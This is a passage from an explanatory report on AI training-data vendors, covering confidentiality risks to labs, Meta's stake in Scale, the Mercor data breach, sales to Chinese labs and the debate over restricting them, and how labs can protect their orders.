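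These sales might be more profitable than work for labs. A bank that wants to test an AI agent already employs people who know how the bank works, so Mercor could supply the method and software and pay fewer contractors. But the bank might need only one benchmark and a few weeks of training, while a lab orders new data all year. Mercor would also have to win and serve hundreds of customers like this to replace the revenue from one lab, and each would have its own systems and rules.

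Mercor's fundraising material lists three financial companies, Ramp, Blue Owl and Citi, as clients, but what they pay isn't public. Mercor's sales to all customers other than model makers, including AI startups, were about $55 million in the first half of 2026, so sales to ordinary businesses must have been smaller. Mercor will have competition, because Scale has also turned to businesses and governments. Appen's earlier attempt to find new kinds of customers ended in a large write-down.

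## What happens when a supplier also serves a rival, belongs to one or is hacked?

To order useful data, a lab has to show the vendor where its model is weak. It then has to trust the vendor with that knowledge, even though the vendor may also be working for its rivals.

### What a vendor learns from its orders

Suppose a lab orders rubrics for lease reviews like the café owner's. The vendor learns from the subject alone which skill the lab is working on. It also learns from the instructions how the lab grades answers, such as how many points it gives for noticing that overdue rent suspends the right to leave and how many for plain English.

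The lab's reaction to the first batch reveals more. Suppose the vendor delivers 100 leases where the answer depends on two clauses and 100 where it depends on five. The lab sends back 90 of the two-clause leases as too easy and keeps 80 of the five-clause leases. The vendor then has a good idea of what an unreleased model can do and where it fails. If the lab also orders preference comparisons, the vendor receives thousands of that model's answers, and a rival that obtained them could use them as demonstrations.

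Knowledge of a model's weak points goes out of date within months because the lab fixes them. Grading methods stay useful for longer, since a rival can apply a good legal rubric to its own model. Fenkell writes in Scale's *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (2026) that training data reflects the priorities of the labs that ordered it and shows the direction of their models' development.

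A rival can benefit even if nobody leaks a file. A project manager who spends months learning how one lab grades contracts will probably write better instructions for the next lab. Labs also gain from this, since each hires people who learned the job on projects a competitor paid for.

### Meta buys 49% of Scale

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, which valued the company at about $29 billion. Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, left to run Meta's AI work.

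Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that rival labs feared Meta would learn about their strategy and technology. OpenAI stopped using Scale for data annotation, which TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with 1B revenue* (2025) attributes to the conflict of interest.

Scale said it would remain independent and safeguard its customers' data. According to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, but Wang is both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer. He could therefore still hear about Scale's customers at board meetings.

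No public evidence shows that Wang or anyone else passed a customer's secrets to Meta. But customers would struggle to detect such a leak, and with Surge, Mercor and Handshake all eager to take over Scale's work, leaving was easier than checking whether the assurances were good. Even Meta kept using Scale's competitors. It had about 5,000 people on a Mercor project that autumn and hired Surge to write prompts and rubrics.

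About a month after the deal, Scale cut roughly 14% of its workforce, according to *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026). Jason Droege was interim chief executive until August 2026, when Francis deSouza, Google Cloud's former chief operating officer, took over. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Scale's applications business was on track to overtake its data business within 18 months.

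Scale now builds AI systems for large companies and government agencies, and recently signed the Mayo Clinic and the law firm Simpson Thacher. It aims for more than $1 billion in revenue in 2026, which it had told investors to expect in 2024. In the same market, Mercor and Handshake have grown many times over.

In early December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs from its frontier data team, which helps labs train and test their models. Scale spokesperson Joe Osborne said the company was "continuing to invest in our frontier data business" and was restructuring the team to suit what labs and other businesses now need.

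The lost customers have probably not returned. Faisal, following up a Business Insider report, describes the team as working for labs "including OpenAI and Google", and 茄子 wrote in July that Scale had long served both. Either description could come from an old customer list. On 1 December, Sina Finance named the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the Pentagon as customers, but not OpenAI or Google. Neither lab appears to have announced a return, and Scale would have had less reason to cut this team if two of its biggest customers had come back.

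### The breach at Mercor

On 30 March 2026 a group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor. In *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, Kannegieter writes that the data allegedly included candidates' profiles and personal details, video interviews, source code and company secrets. The breach itself is not in dispute, but most of the public information about what was taken comes from the hackers' own claims.

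The size of the stolen data is a poor guide to how much training data it contained. At a modest video quality, a 20-minute interview takes up about 150 megabytes, so nearly 27,000 interviews alone could fill four terabytes. Rubrics are much smaller, and if each took up 10 kilobytes, 10,000 of them would fit in the space of one interview.

The thieves allegedly wanted $1 million for the data and would sell it to more than one buyer. Mercor was then paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day, so a buyer could have gotten the results of many projects for less than Mercor paid them in a day. Kannegieter expects developers that are trying to catch up, especially in China, to look for data from this breach and any later ones. There is no public evidence that a lab bought the stolen data.

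Meta paused its work with Mercor within days, reportedly because the breach might have exposed how labs develop their models. By July, Dina wrote that the breach had "cost" Mercor Meta as a customer. The pause was still in force late that month, and there seems to be no later news of it. It protected files Meta would otherwise have sent to Mercor, but not those it had already sent.

Mercor's other big customers seem to have stayed, since its annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June. Labs may have concluded that the stolen files contained little that belonged to them. They may also have had nowhere else to find so many experts at short notice.

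The contractors are in a worse position than the labs. Kannegieter writes that the exposed details included Social Security numbers, which are much harder to replace than a password. Groups of contractors were preparing class actions within about two weeks, and some have since sued. No judgment or settlement appears to be public.

### What American vendors sell to Chinese labs

At a machine-learning conference in Seoul in August 2026, salespeople from the big American vendors found Chinese labs looking to buy specific kinds of data. Tencent wanted data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI. This account comes from a Forbes report of 5 August, summarised in Roko's Basilisk's *The $500M Side Door*.

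Forbes also reported an estimate that China's six largest labs spend about $500 million a year with American vendors. The figure came from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who based it on market estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Those executives had to guess what the other four labs spend.

The figures for individual vendors add up to less than a sixth of the $500 million total. Forbes reported that Chinese labs provided about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter. That revenue was probably around $345 million, so their share would be about $7 million, or $28 million a year. AfterQuery gets at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers, which brings the sum to about $78 million. Surge is big enough to supply much of the rest, but it doesn't disclose its customers.

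In December, Foody confirmed that Mercor had Chinese clients but said they accounted for less than 1% of revenue, according to *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (Куликова, 2026), which also draws on Forbes. Both percentages could be right if they cover different periods. But a falling share would be a little surprising, because Mercor plans to open an Asian office partly to win Chinese developers.

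A Chinese estimate is harder to reconcile with the $500 million. Huxiu puts China's whole core budget for advanced training data at 1 to 2 billion yuan, or at most about $300 million. The Forbes figure covers all kinds of data labelling, so it may include a lot of simpler work. If it doesn't, at least one of the estimates is badly wrong.

On 11 November the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine vendors to work for Chinese labs: Mercor, Surge, Turing, AfterQuery, Invisible, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI and Eaglepoint. According to EconoTimes, ChinaTalk cautioned that its evidence and the type of work varied by company. ChinaTalk had reviewed data indicating that Mercor sold programming environments to Alibaba. It didn't establish that any vendor had sold environments for hacking or biology, which would be the most worrying kinds.

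### Should the United States restrict the sales?

American export rules limit which chips Chinese labs can buy, but no rule stops a vendor from selling them training data. Some officials and analysts want to change that. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that the government could stop the sales under existing law. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, wants vendors that seek US government contracts to give up their Chinese customers. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) reports his objection that vendors are selling American expertise to firms with ties to China's military.

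Some vendors serve both sides. Surge has listed the US Army and Air Force as customers, and Mercor told its staff in July that it had won a federal contract. In November two House committees recommended that Congress examine the sales.

The main argument for restriction is that Chinese labs are buying the benefit of methods that American labs paid vendors to develop. For example, a vendor learns to write good accounting tasks during a custom project for OpenAI or Anthropic, then uses the same methods to make a standard dataset. A Chinese lab that buys the dataset skips months of trial and error. SemiAnalysis believes that environments from Surge played a major part in improving two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. If so, the sales matter more than their share of vendors' revenue suggests. But nobody has published a test that separates the effect of the environments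 from the labs' own work.

Sean Cai, a data consultant, told Forbes that a ban would hurt American open-source developers, because only the two or three richest labs could afford to build their own networks of experts. He seems to assume that vendors need Chinese money to keep serving smaller customers. Mercor clearly doesn't, if China provides 1 or 2% of its revenue. AfterQuery might, since $50 million was up to half of its annualised revenue early in the year.

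A stronger objection is that Chinese labs could buy elsewhere. Appen, for example, is Australian and already gets most of its revenue from China. An American ban would send Appen more customers unless Australia joined in, and would also help China's own vendors.

Roko's Basilisk raises a more basic difficulty, that a rule would have to define which professional expertise people may sell abroad. It calls this "a line no democracy has ever had to draw", but American rules have restricted US citizens from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips since 2022. Congress could also exempt individual contractors by limiting a ban to finished datasets and environments. Officials would still have to decide which rubrics threaten national security, and most rubrics cover subjects closer to leases than to weapons research.

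Several of the people calling for limits compete with the vendors they criticise. Scale refused a deal with ByteDance in 2024, and Fenkell says it has turned down revenue under a long-standing policy of not selling to Chinese labs. Scale deserves credit for that, but a ban would now cost it nothing and its rivals tens of millions of dollars. The founders of Scale and micro1 have both attacked Mercor over its Chinese sales. Foody denies that Mercor is helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

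In *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI devt* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times presents McCaul's demand as a sign of American anxiety and points out how small one vendor's Chinese revenue is. But Chinese regulators have themselves reportedly discussed restricting training-data exports, so Beijing doesn't seem to regard the data as an ordinary product either.

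### China's own suppliers

Chinese labs don't depend on American vendors for everything. Baidu, Tencent and SenseTime have their own data operations, and China also has specialist companies such as Datatang and Dataocean AI. Investors have rushed into newer vendors, and Huxiu reports that some less than a year old are worth $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Osawa's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* describes a company valued at 33 times its $30 million in orders.

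The best material is expensive. A record of real user behaviour sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and a complete record of complicated work across several programs sells for about 10,000 yuan, or nearly $1,500. But buyers have found vendors stealing data, listing experts who do none of the work and counting gambling turnover as revenue. Large labs now test each supplier's data by training with and without it, and permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't help.

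Many Chinese technology companies keep control of simpler labelling work. *Global data empires* (Wu, 2025) found that American companies often outsource it to other firms and online platforms, while Chinese companies keep it in-house or send it to centres in poorer inland provinces. The Chinese companies own or tightly control these centres because they fear leaks, according to Sixth Tone's *Behind China’s AI Boom Are Computer Rooms Full of Rural Workers*. One community offered a technology company three years of free space and then subsidies, and workers there got 50 yuan a day to attend training sessions when orders ran out. The local government thus covered some of the cost of idle weeks, a cost American vendors mostly leave to their contractors.

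Accuracy at company-owned centres can reach 97 or 98%, higher than at most outside suppliers, according to a manager at one of the technology companies. But a centre staffed by parents who label street scenes while their children are at school can't supply specialists such as tax accountants. When Chinese labs need professional judgement, they must, like American labs, either build their own network of experts or trust another company's.

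### How buyers can protect themselves

A lab can ask for a separate team, with its own managers, experts and storage, that does no work for competitors. A manager is then less likely to reuse one lab's grading rules in another's project. But the vendor's executives still see every account, and a separate team offers little protection if a competitor owns the vendor. Contractors can also leave the project and join another vendor the same week. Full-time staff are less likely to do so, which is one advantage of Handshake's decision to employ experts (about 800, according to Huxiu).

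The lab can also pay four or five times the ordinary price for exclusive use of an environment. The vendor then can't resell that product, but its staff still know how they made it. If the contract covers 300 lease tasks, they could write a rival 300 different ones that test the same weakness. A contract could forbid that too, but the lab would struggle to prove that one lease task had inspired another, and exclusivity wouldn't stop someone from stealing the environment.

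Using several suppliers means that each sees only part of the lab's plans. Suppose a lab divides its orders equally among four vendors, and each has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%,

compared with 5% if the lab uses a single vendor. A breach would usually expose a quarter of the orders instead of all of them, so the expected loss is the same. The lab has swapped a small risk of a disaster for a larger risk of a moderate leak. It can also drop one vendor without stopping its work, as Google could when Meta bought into Scale. The benefit shrinks if all four vendors use the same software, or if the same accountant works for three of them.

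Strict limits on access are probably the best defence against hackers. The lab can have contractors work inside its own system, show them only the tasks they need, hide which model wrote each answer and remove their access when the project ends. The vendor then holds few of the lab's files that hackers could steal. But reviewers have to see a rubric to check it, and people can remember or photograph what they see. These limits also don't protect the contractors' personal data, because the vendor still needs their names, tax details and bank accounts to pay them.
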